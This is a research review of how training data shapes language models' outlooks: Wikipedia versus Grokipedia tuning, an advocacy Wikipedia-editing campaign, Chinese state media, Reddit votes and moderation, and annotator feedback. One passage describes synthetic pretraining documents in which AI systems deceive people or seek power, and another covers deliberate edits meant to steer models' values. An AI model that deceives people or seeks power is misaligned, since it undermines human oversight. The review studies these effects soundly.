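Training on edited text can change a model's outlook, at least when it comes late. In experiments on models that had already been trained, fairly small amounts of edited text changed whose political arguments a model accepted and how favourably it wrote about a government. But no published study seems to have trained models from scratch with different numbers of passes over one source, such as Wikipedia, and compared their outlooks.

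### The same subjects from two encyclopedias

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, trained two of Alibaba's finished models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, a little further on encyclopedia articles about politics. They chose 52,304 articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, whose text comes from a language model. They trained one copy of each model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions. Training was a single pass through the articles, about 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger.

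They then tested how readily each copy accepted arguments from the left and from the right:

1. The model gives its opinion on one of 62 statements from the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire.
2. Another model plays a speaker with a given political orientation, who argues for or against the statement over five turns.
3. A panel of models judges whether the tested model's final reply accepts the speaker's argument. On a sample of 100 replies, the panel's judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators.

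Speakers of every orientation argue both sides of every statement, but for different reasons. For example, a speaker on the left might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a speaker on the right because the state is overreaching. So a model's preference for speakers on the left can't come only from a preference for the left's usual positions.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned on Wikipedia | Tuned on Grokipedia |
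|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

*Probability of accepting an argument from the left minus the probability of accepting one from the right, in percentage points, from Elbouanani and colleagues. The figures adjust for the side the speaker argued and how expert the speaker sounded, among other things.*

Tuning on Grokipedia removed the preference for the left in both models, and neither of the remaining gaps differs significantly from zero. Without this tuning, all four models that the researchers tested were more receptive to the left, including when the arguments came from real people on the site Debate.org. There, the models ended up accepting the arguments of 39.0% of speakers on the left and 15.5% of speakers on the right.

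This is good evidence that changing the text can change how a model treats political arguments, because the starting models, subjects and settings were the same. It doesn't show which feature of the text mattered, because the two encyclopedias differ in more than their slant. The results also concern the difference between speakers, so the models' own positions may have moved by more or less than the table suggests. A gap of zero isn't necessarily the fairest result, because one side's arguments could be better.

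### Why Wikipedia changed so little

Tuning on Wikipedia narrowed the gap by 3.1 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger one. If every extra pass over Wikipedia gave a model a little more of the site's mild left lean, the gap should have grown. The experiment is therefore some evidence against this simple version of the hypothesis.

The narrowing may not mean much. For the smaller model, the margins of error before and after tuning overlap. For the larger model they don't, but Elbouanani and colleagues used only one random seed, so another run might have given a somewhat different result.

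Tuning on any text might also weaken habits that a model learned in post-training. Checking this would require a third copy tuned on something unrelated to politics, such as articles about chemistry. Without one, we can use the Wikipedia result as a rough estimate of the effect of tuning on any encyclopedia. On that assumption, about 3 of the 17 points by which Grokipedia shifted the smaller model would come from the tuning itself, and about 14 from the differences between the encyclopedias. For the larger model, about 6 points would come from the tuning and about 8 from the differences.

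Another likely reason for the small change is that the models had already been trained on Wikipedia. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, six months before Grokipedia launched, so the Grokipedia articles were new to the models. Their pretraining had almost certainly included many of the Wikipedia articles, which left them less to learn from those. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to Wikipedia, and the small change doesn't show that Wikipedia had little influence during pretraining. It also doesn't show whether Wikipedia caused all, some or none of the original 16-point gap.

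### Tracing 125 edits by animal welfare advocates

Following particular edits into a model would help show what Wikipedia's editors contribute. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) tried this in *Small edits, large models*, using the work of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. The group had made 125 edits to 115 pages. One edit describes a restaurant owner's commitment to stop using eggs from caged hens, and a charity's criticism of its slow progress.

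The researchers used two methods of data attribution, which means estimating how much each training document influences a model's predictions.

The first, TrackStar, compares gradients. A text's gradient is the list of small adjustments that training on it would make to the model's parameters. TrackStar computes the gradients of a document and a query, and scores the document highly if both would move the parameters in a similar direction. In the flooded town example, a paragraph about the neglected flood wall would probably score well for the query "Why did the flood wall fail?", because training on either text would change the model in similar ways.

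Brazilek and colleagues applied TrackStar to Llama 3.1 8B. They paired 36 sections about animal welfare with 36 other sections from the same articles, such as a company's history or its finances. Then they ranked the sections for 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 general queries about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has. If the topic made no difference, half of the top-ranked sections would be about animal welfare. Animal welfare sections made up 68% of the top five for the animal welfare queries and 52%, about chance, for the general queries.

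This shows that the sections are relevant to the queries, but not that Llama learned anything from them, because TrackStar can score a document whether or not it was in the model's training data.

The second method, MAGIC, comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It trains a model on a small set of documents, records each step, then works backwards to estimate how the model's error on a query would change if one document had been left out. The researchers tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 sections from the campaign and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, using five different shuffles of the documents. The ten most influential documents for animal welfare queries all came from the campaign every time, compared with four to six of the ten for general queries. To check the estimates, the researchers left out groups of documents, and the estimates ranked the groups correctly in all ten runs.

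The most consistently influential edits contained concrete details, such as a dated promise to switch to cage-free eggs. Scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's position rarely ranked near the top. The exact rankings changed somewhat with the order of training.

Finally, the researchers tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the campaign's sections and another on the random passages, and measured each copy's perplexity. (Lower is better.)

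| Model | On animal welfare text | On random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Tuned on the campaign's sections | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Tuned on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

*From Brazilek and colleagues.*

The headline figure, a 32% improvement on animal welfare text, compares the two tuned models. The improvement over the untuned model is 29%. Each tuned model improved only on the kind of text it trained on.

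It isn't clear how much of this is memorisation, since a model should be better at predicting any passage it has just trained on. The researchers describe the animal welfare text as "held-out" in their abstract, meaning that the model didn't train on it. But in their methods section, they describe testing each copy on both sets of training text and mention no separate test set.

### Topic or framing?

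Brazilek and colleagues' results support the claim that training a model on text about animal welfare makes it better at predicting such text. This is weaker than their conclusion that a small editing campaign can shape the values of language models.

The main problem is that the controls differ in topic from the text being tested. Suppose the council in the flooded town writes a paragraph defending its maintenance of the wall, and a resident writes one attacking it. Training on either paragraph would help a model predict text about the wall much more than training on random passages about football or chemistry. Both paragraphs would therefore score highly on the test, despite their opposite slants. Similarly, a section by the egg industry about its cages might have ranked as highly as the campaign's. TrackStar's paired sections control for the article, but they also differ in topic.

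Isolating the editors' framing would require several accounts of the same animal welfare dispute, written by people with different views. The researchers acknowledge that controls matched by topic could help with this. A model can get better at predicting an activist's writing without becoming more sympathetic to animals, and the researchers also acknowledge that they measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells people.

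The models in these tests are small by current standards, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Gnauck belongs to the campaign, and the researchers disclose affiliations with animal welfare organisations. These ties are a reason to want a replication by someone with less at stake, especially since the researchers recommend Wikipedia editing to other advocates as a cheap way to influence AI.

Even so, the edits could matter by making a topic more prominent. If an article on a restaurant chain had nothing about animals before the campaign and has a section on caged hens afterwards, a model trained on it may be more likely to mention hens when someone asks about the chain. This is plausible and easy to test by asking a model about the chain without mentioning animals, but Brazilek and colleagues didn't report such a test.

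### How much would a large training run dilute the edits?

Brazilek and colleagues say that the influence of these edits is "already baked into" the most advanced models. To support this, they estimate how much weaker the edits' influence would be in a model trained on 15 trillion tokens than in their 1-billion-parameter model, for which they assume about 1 trillion tokens. They give Wikipedia a weight of 3 and assume 3 passes:

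dilution = 15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

On this estimate, an edit would have a little over half as much influence in the larger model. The final range, which allows for some uncertainty, is dilution by a factor of between 2 and 5.

The formula counts the same repetition twice, because in The Pile, the source cited for the weight of 3, that weight is the number of passes. Counting the repetition once gives a dilution of 5, at the top of the stated range.

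Published mixes give similar or larger figures. Soofi S's plan of five passes over English Wikipedia in a first phase of 23 trillion tokens gives 4.6. Olmo 3's pretraining, with 0.68 passes in 5.93 trillion tokens, gives 8.7, and the same number of passes in a run of 15 trillion tokens would give 22. The researchers base their low estimate partly on the claim that every known mix upweights Wikipedia, but Olmo 3's pretraining mix barely does.

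A more serious problem with the starting point is that the measured effects came from tuning on 236 documents, half of which were the campaign's own sections, rather than from a training run of 1 trillion tokens. If each of the 118 sections has 300 tokens (an assumption for illustration), three passes over all of them would supply about 7 of every billion tokens in a run of 15 trillion. That share is roughly 70 million times smaller than the half they made up in the tuning documents.

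A text's influence probably doesn't shrink in exact proportion to its share of the training data, and larger models can memorise rarer things. But the small model in *Train Once, Answer All* needed a text to make up about 30,000 of every billion training tokens to learn its facts robustly, and the campaign's edits alone would fall far short of that.

Brazilek and colleagues reply that newspapers, trade magazines and charities report the same promises and broken promises as the edits. This is a good reason to think that a large model has learned about them, but also a reason to give Wikipedia less of the credit, since the model might have learned the facts without the edits. The editors' distinct contribution would then be to put these facts in an article about a restaurant chain, where a model learns to connect them with the chain's name.

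### Chinese state media

A government that controls the press can decide the content of much of the text in a language without editing Wikipedia. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines whether this affects language models. Its main case is state-coordinated media in China, meaning news that the state scripts or curates.

They first looked for this news in CulturaX, an open multilingual collection of web text, by searching for matching sequences of five words. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%. So a source that makes up a small part of a collection can still supply much of the training text on one subject.

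Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for memorised text. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, and the models produced the expected second half between 3% and 10% of the time, at least as often as for phrases from general Chinese web text. This suggests that the models' training data included the state's wording, or copies of it, but it doesn't show that the wording affected the views the models express.

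They therefore gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, additional pretraining on state-coordinated media and asked it about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After only 6,400 documents, it answered questions in Chinese more favourably than the original model nearly 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had no effect. The training also made answers in other languages more favourable, most of all in languages with writing systems similar to Chinese, which share some of the same tokens.

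The 80% figure alone doesn't separate the effect of state media from the effect of adding any Chinese text. But the model changed in the direction one would expect from state media, and the number of documents is small.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions about China in both Chinese and English. Nine human annotators, who didn't know which language each answer had come from, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked chatbots, and with questions about Russia and North Korea in those countries' languages. The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, but when the team repeated them on newer models, the answers about China were still more favourable in Chinese.

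Across 37 countries where one language dominates, models answered questions about the government more favourably in the local language than in English if the country had less media freedom. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little.

These audits are correlational. People who write in Chinese may differ from people who write in English for many reasons besides state media, and companies may post-train their models differently in each language. Censorship also removes criticism, so the favourable answers could come from missing text as much as from the state's own articles. The training experiment shows that the state's articles can have this effect, but not how much of the difference in commercial models they explain.

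State media is a strong case of editorial control affecting a model's outlook, but the model's builders didn't need to favour the source. Much of the extra weight came from the state, which can require many outlets to publish similar text. Wikipedia's editors can't do that. If English Wikipedia describes a dispute in a slanted way, the training data will usually also include newspapers, blogs and forums that disagree. State media may therefore have a larger effect than a community of editors could achieve with the same number of documents.

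### What late training can show about pretraining

All three research teams trained existing models. This is much cheaper than pretraining a new one, but it changes how much influence a text can have.

In the encyclopedia experiment, the final stage of training used only political articles. Olmo 3's pretraining included about 15 times as many tokens from encyclopedias, but they made up only 0.04% of the mix. The Qwen models were also trained on the articles after post-training, so, unlike in a normal training run, no later stage could dilute or correct what they learned.

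Late training sometimes has only a small effect. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two older models on partisan news and forum posts. The models mostly moved in the expected direction, but most of the shifts were small. Training on news changed the position of one model, RoBERTa, on social issues by an average of 0.64 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

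In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly compared early and late training. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They also trained some of the models on synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text. The AI systems behaved well in one version of these documents and badly in another, for example by deceiving people or seeking power.

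The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between a good action and a bad one. Before post-training, the model without synthetic documents chose the bad action 45% of the time. Documents about good behaviour reduced this to 9%, and those about bad behaviour raised it to 51%. On questions without matching documents, the documents about good behaviour reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about bad behaviour had no effect.

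After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about good behaviour. So about 1% of the pretraining text can affect how a finished assistant behaves, which is important evidence for the hypothesis.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only near the end of training, using about a tenth as many tokens. Before post-training, these late documents changed the models more than documents spread throughout. After post-training, the model trained on documents about good behaviour throughout chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them only at the very end. A token late in training therefore seems to have as much effect as several tokens spread throughout. If this also holds for political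 text, tuning experiments will show a larger effect than the same number of tokens would have in pretraining.

The comparison with Wikipedia is still loose. The synthetic documents were all about how AI systems behave, with nearly 3,000 for each test question they covered. Wikipedia might also make up 1% of a mix, but it spreads that text over millions of subjects. The researchers also trained each version only once, because pretraining is expensive.

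Pretraining a model on more of a source doesn't always give the finished model more of that source's character. In the same experiment, the model trained on text about bad behaviour ended up better behaved after post-training than the ordinary model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found something similar with 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its offensive posts. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and increased 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25%. The models produced more toxic text as the share rose. But when the researchers applied a technique that shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none. They think that training on more toxic text makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly, so it is easier to suppress.

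Adding more text from a slanted source might therefore make the slant easier to remove from the model later, though someone would still have to remove it.

In one test of Wikipedia itself in pretraining, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of The Pile with different sources removed. The model trained without Wikipedia wrote more toxic text. Removing pages that a quality classifier scored low also increased toxic text, even though it improved results on other tests. So Wikipedia and a filter that favours text like Wikipedia's can have opposite effects on toxicity.

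This study comes closest to testing the hypothesis, but it compares training on some Wikipedia text with training on none, and it measures toxicity, which is a poor guide to political outlook. The 4chan study varied the source's share of the training data by adding new posts, so it doesn't show the effect of repeating the same text.

Comparing models pretrained with one, three and five passes over Wikipedia would test this directly, but it would take a lot of computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so three models of that size would need about 60,000 hours. Repeating each run with different random seeds would multiply that total, but it would probably be necessary, because two extra passes over Wikipedia may change a model's answers less than a different seed would.

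## What do Reddit's votes and moderators select?

Reddit's votes favour text that early readers happened to like. Its moderators remove text that breaks a community's rules and, according to one large study, are more likely to remove comments that oppose their own politics. Developers of language models have treated votes as a sign that a web page is good, an answer is helpful, or a reply is supportive. No published study seems to have tested whether selecting text by votes changes a model's outlook.

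### From votes to training data

A post or comment starts with a score of 1. Each upvote adds a point and each downvote takes one away. A higher score usually moves the text up the page. Reddit calls these points karma.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe how OpenAI used karma to build WebText, the only training data for its model GPT-2. They wanted pages that people had already picked out, but paying someone to sort through the web would have cost too much, so they collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. A post starts at 1, so this means two more upvotes than downvotes from other people. They took 3 karma as a rough sign that users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The rule gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning, about 8 million documents.

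EleutherAI used the same rule for OpenWebText2, with one change. Its *Dataset Replication* explains that EleutherAI adds up the scores of all the posts that link to a page. A page can therefore fail if one community likes it and another dislikes it, or pass without a single vote if people post it three times.

The rule also affected pages that nobody had posted on Reddit. Gao and colleagues filtered the Pile's ordinary web pages with a quality classifier whose only examples of good text came from OpenWebText2, and kept about 24% of the pages. OpenWebText2 and those filtered pages together make up 28% of the Pile. They applied the same idea to other sites, taking only GitHub projects with more than 100 stars and Stack Exchange answers with at least three upvotes.

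Developers can also train a reward model on votes. Researchers at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from 18 Reddit communities where people ask questions, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments, each labeled to show which comment users preferred. Early comments can score higher just because they have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score.

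Suppose someone asks why the town flooded. At nine o'clock one person blames the rainfall, and at noon another blames the neglected wall. If the noon comment ends with 60 points and the earlier one with 40, the dataset records a preference for the wall. If the scores are the other way round, it records nothing, since the rainfall comment may have won by being early. (The classifiers that learn from top-voted answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive have no such safeguard.)

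*LLUMI* (2026), which describes a model that writes replies for mental health communities on Reddit, treats votes as a sign of how supportive a reply is. In some of the 4,390 pairs in its first preference dataset, the model wrote the losing reply and the winner was one of the top two human comments, so no voter had compared the two replies.

| Data | What the builders take votes to show |
|---|---|
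| WebText | Users found the link interesting, educational or funny |
| OpenWebText2 | The linked page is of good quality |
| Stanford Human Preferences | One answer is more helpful than another |
| LLUMI | One reply is more supportive than another |

Voters click the same arrow in all four cases, but its meaning probably varies between communities. The Stanford researchers chose their communities partly because people there seemed to value helpful answers. A model trained on their whole dataset picks the preferred comment 72–73% of the time. But they warn that a model trained on cooking preferences will do badly on questions about cars, which suggests that votes reflect a good deal of local taste. They also warn that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the more factual one.

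Karma depends partly on where and when someone posts, and a chatbot can't learn much from either. *KARMA* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to predict karma and then helps train other models. When the researchers also gave it the community's name and the time of posting, it predicted karma better, but the models trained with it improved less.

### When the first vote is random

A comment may have many upvotes because it is good or because its first votes happened to be favorable. Researchers have assigned the first vote at random to separate these two causes.

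In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly changed the ratings of some of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely than an untouched one to get a positive vote from the next person who saw it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but other users more than made up for them with upvotes. The artificial upvotes raised ratings in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT or general news.

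*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports a similar experiment on Reddit itself. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program picked a new post every two minutes, waited up to an hour, and then gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It checked the score four days later. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) adds a parallel experiment on comments.

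| Experiment | Number of items | After a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a similar site (Muchnik and colleagues) | 101,281 | +25% | Users corrected it |
| Reddit posts (Glenski and colleagues) | 93,019 | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | 96,486 | No clear change in the average | −37.4% |

*Average change in the final score. The Reddit figures leave out the researchers' own vote.*

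A random upvote also made a Reddit post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points. The averages are somewhat uncertain because a few very popular posts strongly affect them, but the experiments consistently show that one early vote can affect later ones.

They disagree about downvotes, and it isn't clear why. One possible reason is that Reddit sorts comments by score, so a downvoted comment moves out of sight before anyone can correct it.

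These results come from random votes, so they don't show that Reddit's scores have a political slant. The effects of random votes would mostly average out over millions of posts. But real first votes come from whoever is looking at new posts, and if those people share a view, the influence of early votes on later ones would amplify it. The Stanford researchers acknowledge this problem. Comparing timestamps corrects for the head start of early comments, but not for the influence of visible scores on later voters.

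### Who votes, and on what

Glenski and colleagues estimated that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view, though they didn't measure this directly.

Reddit users often vote on links they haven't read. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded all the activity of 309 Reddit users on the site for a year and found that they cast 73% of their post votes without first viewing the content. This is a serious problem for WebText's rule, which uses the votes on a link to judge the linked page. Many of those voters were judging a headline and perhaps the website's name. Votes on comments should be a better guide to the text, because voters can read a comment without clicking.

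The Stanford researchers, citing the Pew Research Center, describe Reddit's users as disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Their politics lean modestly left. In a University of Michigan study of political comments, users averaged 58 on a scale from 0 (Republican) to 100 (Democrat), as reported in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024). Communities differ widely, however. *Echo Tunnels* (Mok, Inzlicht and Anderson, 2023) examined news links across the whole site and traced most of its polarisation to small, very partisan communities that share a minority of the links. *Polarization and echo chambers in Reddit's political discourse* (Cirulli, Desiderio and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common view that Reddit resists echo chambers better than Twitter or Facebook does.

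If people sort themselves into like-minded communities, a high score on a political comment mainly shows that the comment suited the community where it appeared.

### Does a threshold of 3 only remove spam?

WebText's threshold of 3 karma is so low that it might remove little besides spam. In that case, we could not learn much about Reddit users' tastes from it.

But most posts probably fall short of the threshold. In the experiment on Reddit posts, at least half ended with a score of 2 or less. Some of those were surely spam, but a post can also stay at 1 or 2 because hardly anyone saw it. Luck matters quite a lot near the threshold, because a single upvote decides whether the page linked from a post at 2 enters the training data. A random downvote lowered the median score from 2 to 1, even after the researchers took out their own vote.

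We can't measure what the threshold removes by comparing OpenWebText2's two versions. EleutherAI lists 69.5 million documents in the raw version and 17.1 million in the cleaned one, but the cleaning also removed near-duplicates, so we can't attribute the whole difference to votes. The raw version may not even contain low-scoring pages, because Gao and colleagues describe applying the threshold before downloading the pages, while EleutherAI's documentation puts that step afterwards.

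The objection is stronger for political slant. A link needs only two net upvotes from the community where someone posts it, so a small conservative forum can get its favourite pages into WebText about as easily as a small liberal one. If the threshold were 2,000, a post would need a large audience to reach it, and the taste of Reddit's majority would count for much more.

The threshold may therefore matter less than the decision to start from Reddit's links, because a page that nobody posts never gets a score. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most pages to the open imitation of WebText, and that probably has more to do with what Redditors read and share than with the difference between 2 points and 3.

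### What moderators remove

Reddit's volunteer moderators remove many posts and comments. *Who, Why, and How* analyses 11.8 million moderation events in 61,261 communities between 2021 and 2025.

Moderators use software to remove some comments. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) reports that the average number of removed comments per community was below 0.03 in each year from 2011 to 2014, then jumped to 197 in 2015 and later reached 845. The total number of comments didn't jump in the same way. The paper attributes the jump in removals to AutoModerator, a program that applies rules the moderators write. That is plausible, but moderators were certainly removing comments before 2015, so the near-zero figures suggest that the records also changed.

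Justin Huang and colleagues at the University of Michigan provide the main evidence of political bias. They estimated the politics of users and moderators in over a hundred local communities, and analysed removed comments from 1.2 million users. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own political orientation, according to the study's abstract, which the blog Mesazona (2024) reposted. Huang said in an interview that the bias isn't limited to one side (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*).

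Comments from the other side might also break more rules, for instance because outsiders come to a community to pick fights. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers describe an experiment in which they controlled how offensive each side's comments were. They asked people for their views on abortion, and two weeks later asked them to help moderate a university blog. The blog was fake, and the researchers had written all the comments themselves. Nautilus reports that participants whose view was a strong part of their identity deleted about 13–18% more opposing comments than agreeing ones, compared with 0–9% more for the others. These people weren't Reddit moderators, but someone who volunteers to run a political community may well resemble the first group.

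It's less clear that this bias slants Reddit's text as a whole. Çıtak reports an average of 62 for moderators on the scale where users averaged 58, so the two groups are fairly close. Removals also have to be very lopsided, or very common, to change the balance much. Suppose a community writes 60 comments from the left and 40 from the right, and its moderators remove 5% of the first group and 10% of the second. That leaves 57 and 36, so the left's share rises only from 60% to 61%. The effect could grow if people whose comments are removed stop writing.

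Moderators can also change what people write next. Researchers at the University of Florida found that after a removal, users broke fewer rules and their later posts got more upvotes, especially if someone had explained the removal. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. This is good evidence that a community's rules shape its text, which is the first link of the hypothesis. The lessons need not be political. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) point to community rules and volunteer moderators as a reason incivility is limited on Reddit.

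Some of the norms are about the moderators themselves. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that in 34% of communities, moderation had removed more than 80% of comments containing the word "mod". Many of those comments presumably attacked the moderators, but the study's classifiers, which learned from past removals, also flagged neutral mentions. *The Gray Area* (2026) lists complaints about moderation among the kinds of comment that moderators disagree about. If a model were trained on the comments that remain, its training data would contain less criticism of how Reddit is run than users wrote.

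Whether moderators' removals affect a model depends on who builds the dataset. The Dolma team left out posts that moderators had removed. The Stanford researchers left out comments written by moderators, so their dataset contains the results of moderation but not the moderators' explanations.

### Training on partisan communities

In the best-known experiment on Reddit text and political outlook, published in 2023, Feng and colleagues collected six sets of text of about the same size. Three contained news from the left, centre and right, and three contained Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political communities. They used a classifier to remove hateful posts, then further pretrained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each set.

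They measured the models' positions with the Political Compass, which gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so they had it fill in a blank between "I" and "with this statement" and compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and words like "oppose".

The largest shift they highlight came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, towards the liberal end. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news changed it by 0.64. A single 6-point shift would bring a simple average over three Reddit sets to at least 2, so the researchers must have calculated the 1.60 in some other way, perhaps by letting opposite shifts cancel. News had the larger effect on economic scores, changing them by 0.90 on average, against 0.61 for Reddit text. The researchers describe most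 of the shifts as "relatively small" and suggest that it is hard to alter the leanings a model already has.

They also trained RoBERTa for more passes and on more partisan text. Its social score moved somewhat but not to the extremes, and its economic score stayed near the centre. This counts against the idea that repeating a slanted source keeps moving a model further in the same direction. But these models are small and old, and the researchers list criticisms of the Political Compass, including vague statements and unclear scoring.

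Feng and colleagues also found that models in the GPT family were more socially liberal than BERT and its relatives. They suggest this may be because the older models learned more from books, while later ones learned from web text such as WebText. But the two families also differ in design and size, and the later GPT models had been through post-training, so the training text may not explain the difference.

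The experiment shows that it matters which communities the text comes from. The researchers chose text by the politics of its community rather than by its score, so the experiment doesn't show whether votes matter.

Newer work hasn't settled this. *KARMA* and *LLUMI* both train models on votes to produce better conversation and more supportive replies, but neither compares the models' political or moral views. *VASTU* (2026) tests whether language models can tell which comments a Reddit community approves of, and finds that they struggle. This is mild evidence that reading a lot of Reddit text doesn't teach a model the voters' standards. But scores also depend on a comment's timing and its place in the thread, so some of the errors may occur because votes are an imperfect measure of approval.

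No published study appears to have compared the outlooks of matched models trained with and without WebText's vote threshold. *DataComp-LM* compared classifiers, including one based on Reddit-linked pages, but it measured models' abilities rather than their outlooks.

OpenWebText2 stores each page's Reddit scores and the communities where people posted it, so the materials for a better test mostly exist. Researchers could train one model on pages with at least 3 points and another on the same amount of text from lower-scoring pages, choosing both sets from the same websites, communities and years so that they cover similar topics. If the raw version has no low-scoring pages, they could compare pages that barely passed with pages that got thousands of votes. That would test popularity more than the threshold, but it might be more interesting, since the majority's taste should show most clearly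 in popular pages.

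## How far do annotators' views reach the finished model?

Annotators' judgements change how an assistant answers, but the assistant doesn't simply adopt their views. Developers choose the annotators and tell them what to reward, and the model trained on the annotators' choices keeps some of the values it picked up earlier in training. Developers also increasingly use AI models as judges, which shifts influence from annotators to whoever writes the rules those models follow.

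### From comparisons to a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. Annotators then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. From these pairs they trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single number, its reward. The gap between two rewards gives the predicted preference:

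P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The error measure is the same as in next-token prediction, applied to the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice.

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers about why the small town flooded. Sixty prefer the answer that blames rainfall, and 40 prefer the one that blames the neglected wall. The reward model's average error is lowest when it predicts a 0.6 probability that an annotator prefers the rainfall answer, which needs a reward gap of ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. At this point the reward model still represents the disagreement quite accurately.

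The disagreement mostly disappears in the next step, when the developer trains the assistant to produce answers with high rewards. A penalty, whose strength is called β, discourages the assistant from moving too far from the model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates. (They write it with the inverse of this β.)

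new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the assistant chooses only between these two answers, training multiplies the odds of the rainfall answer by 1.5^(1 ÷ β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Rainfall answer, if it started at 50% | If it started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 94% |
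| 0.02 | about 640 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. Real training stops well short of the theoretical result, so the change would be smaller. Still, the answer preferred by a modest majority of annotators can become the one the assistant gives nearly every time, and users would see no sign that the other 40% disagreed. An answer describing both accounts could avoid this, but only if annotators saw such an answer and preferred it.

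To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison, so its reward model had to infer any disagreement between annotators from labels on similar questions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on annotator disagreement, cites research showing that when developers merge people's labels, training rewards a model equally for decisive choices whether or not annotators agree. The paper recommends keeping each annotator's labels so that a reward model can learn the range of preferences.

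### Forty contractors and their instructions

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. The survey didn't ask about politics.

The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Their disagreements probably weren't due to carelessness, since OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with each other 73% of the time in an earlier project on summaries. An even smaller group can dominate a dataset. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, the five most active of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data.

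Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which contractors they used. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for those in the training groups. Swapping some contractors for others from the same vendors would therefore have made little difference on average. But the average covers all kinds of tasks, including a lot of story writing and brainstorming, so the differences on contested questions could still be large.

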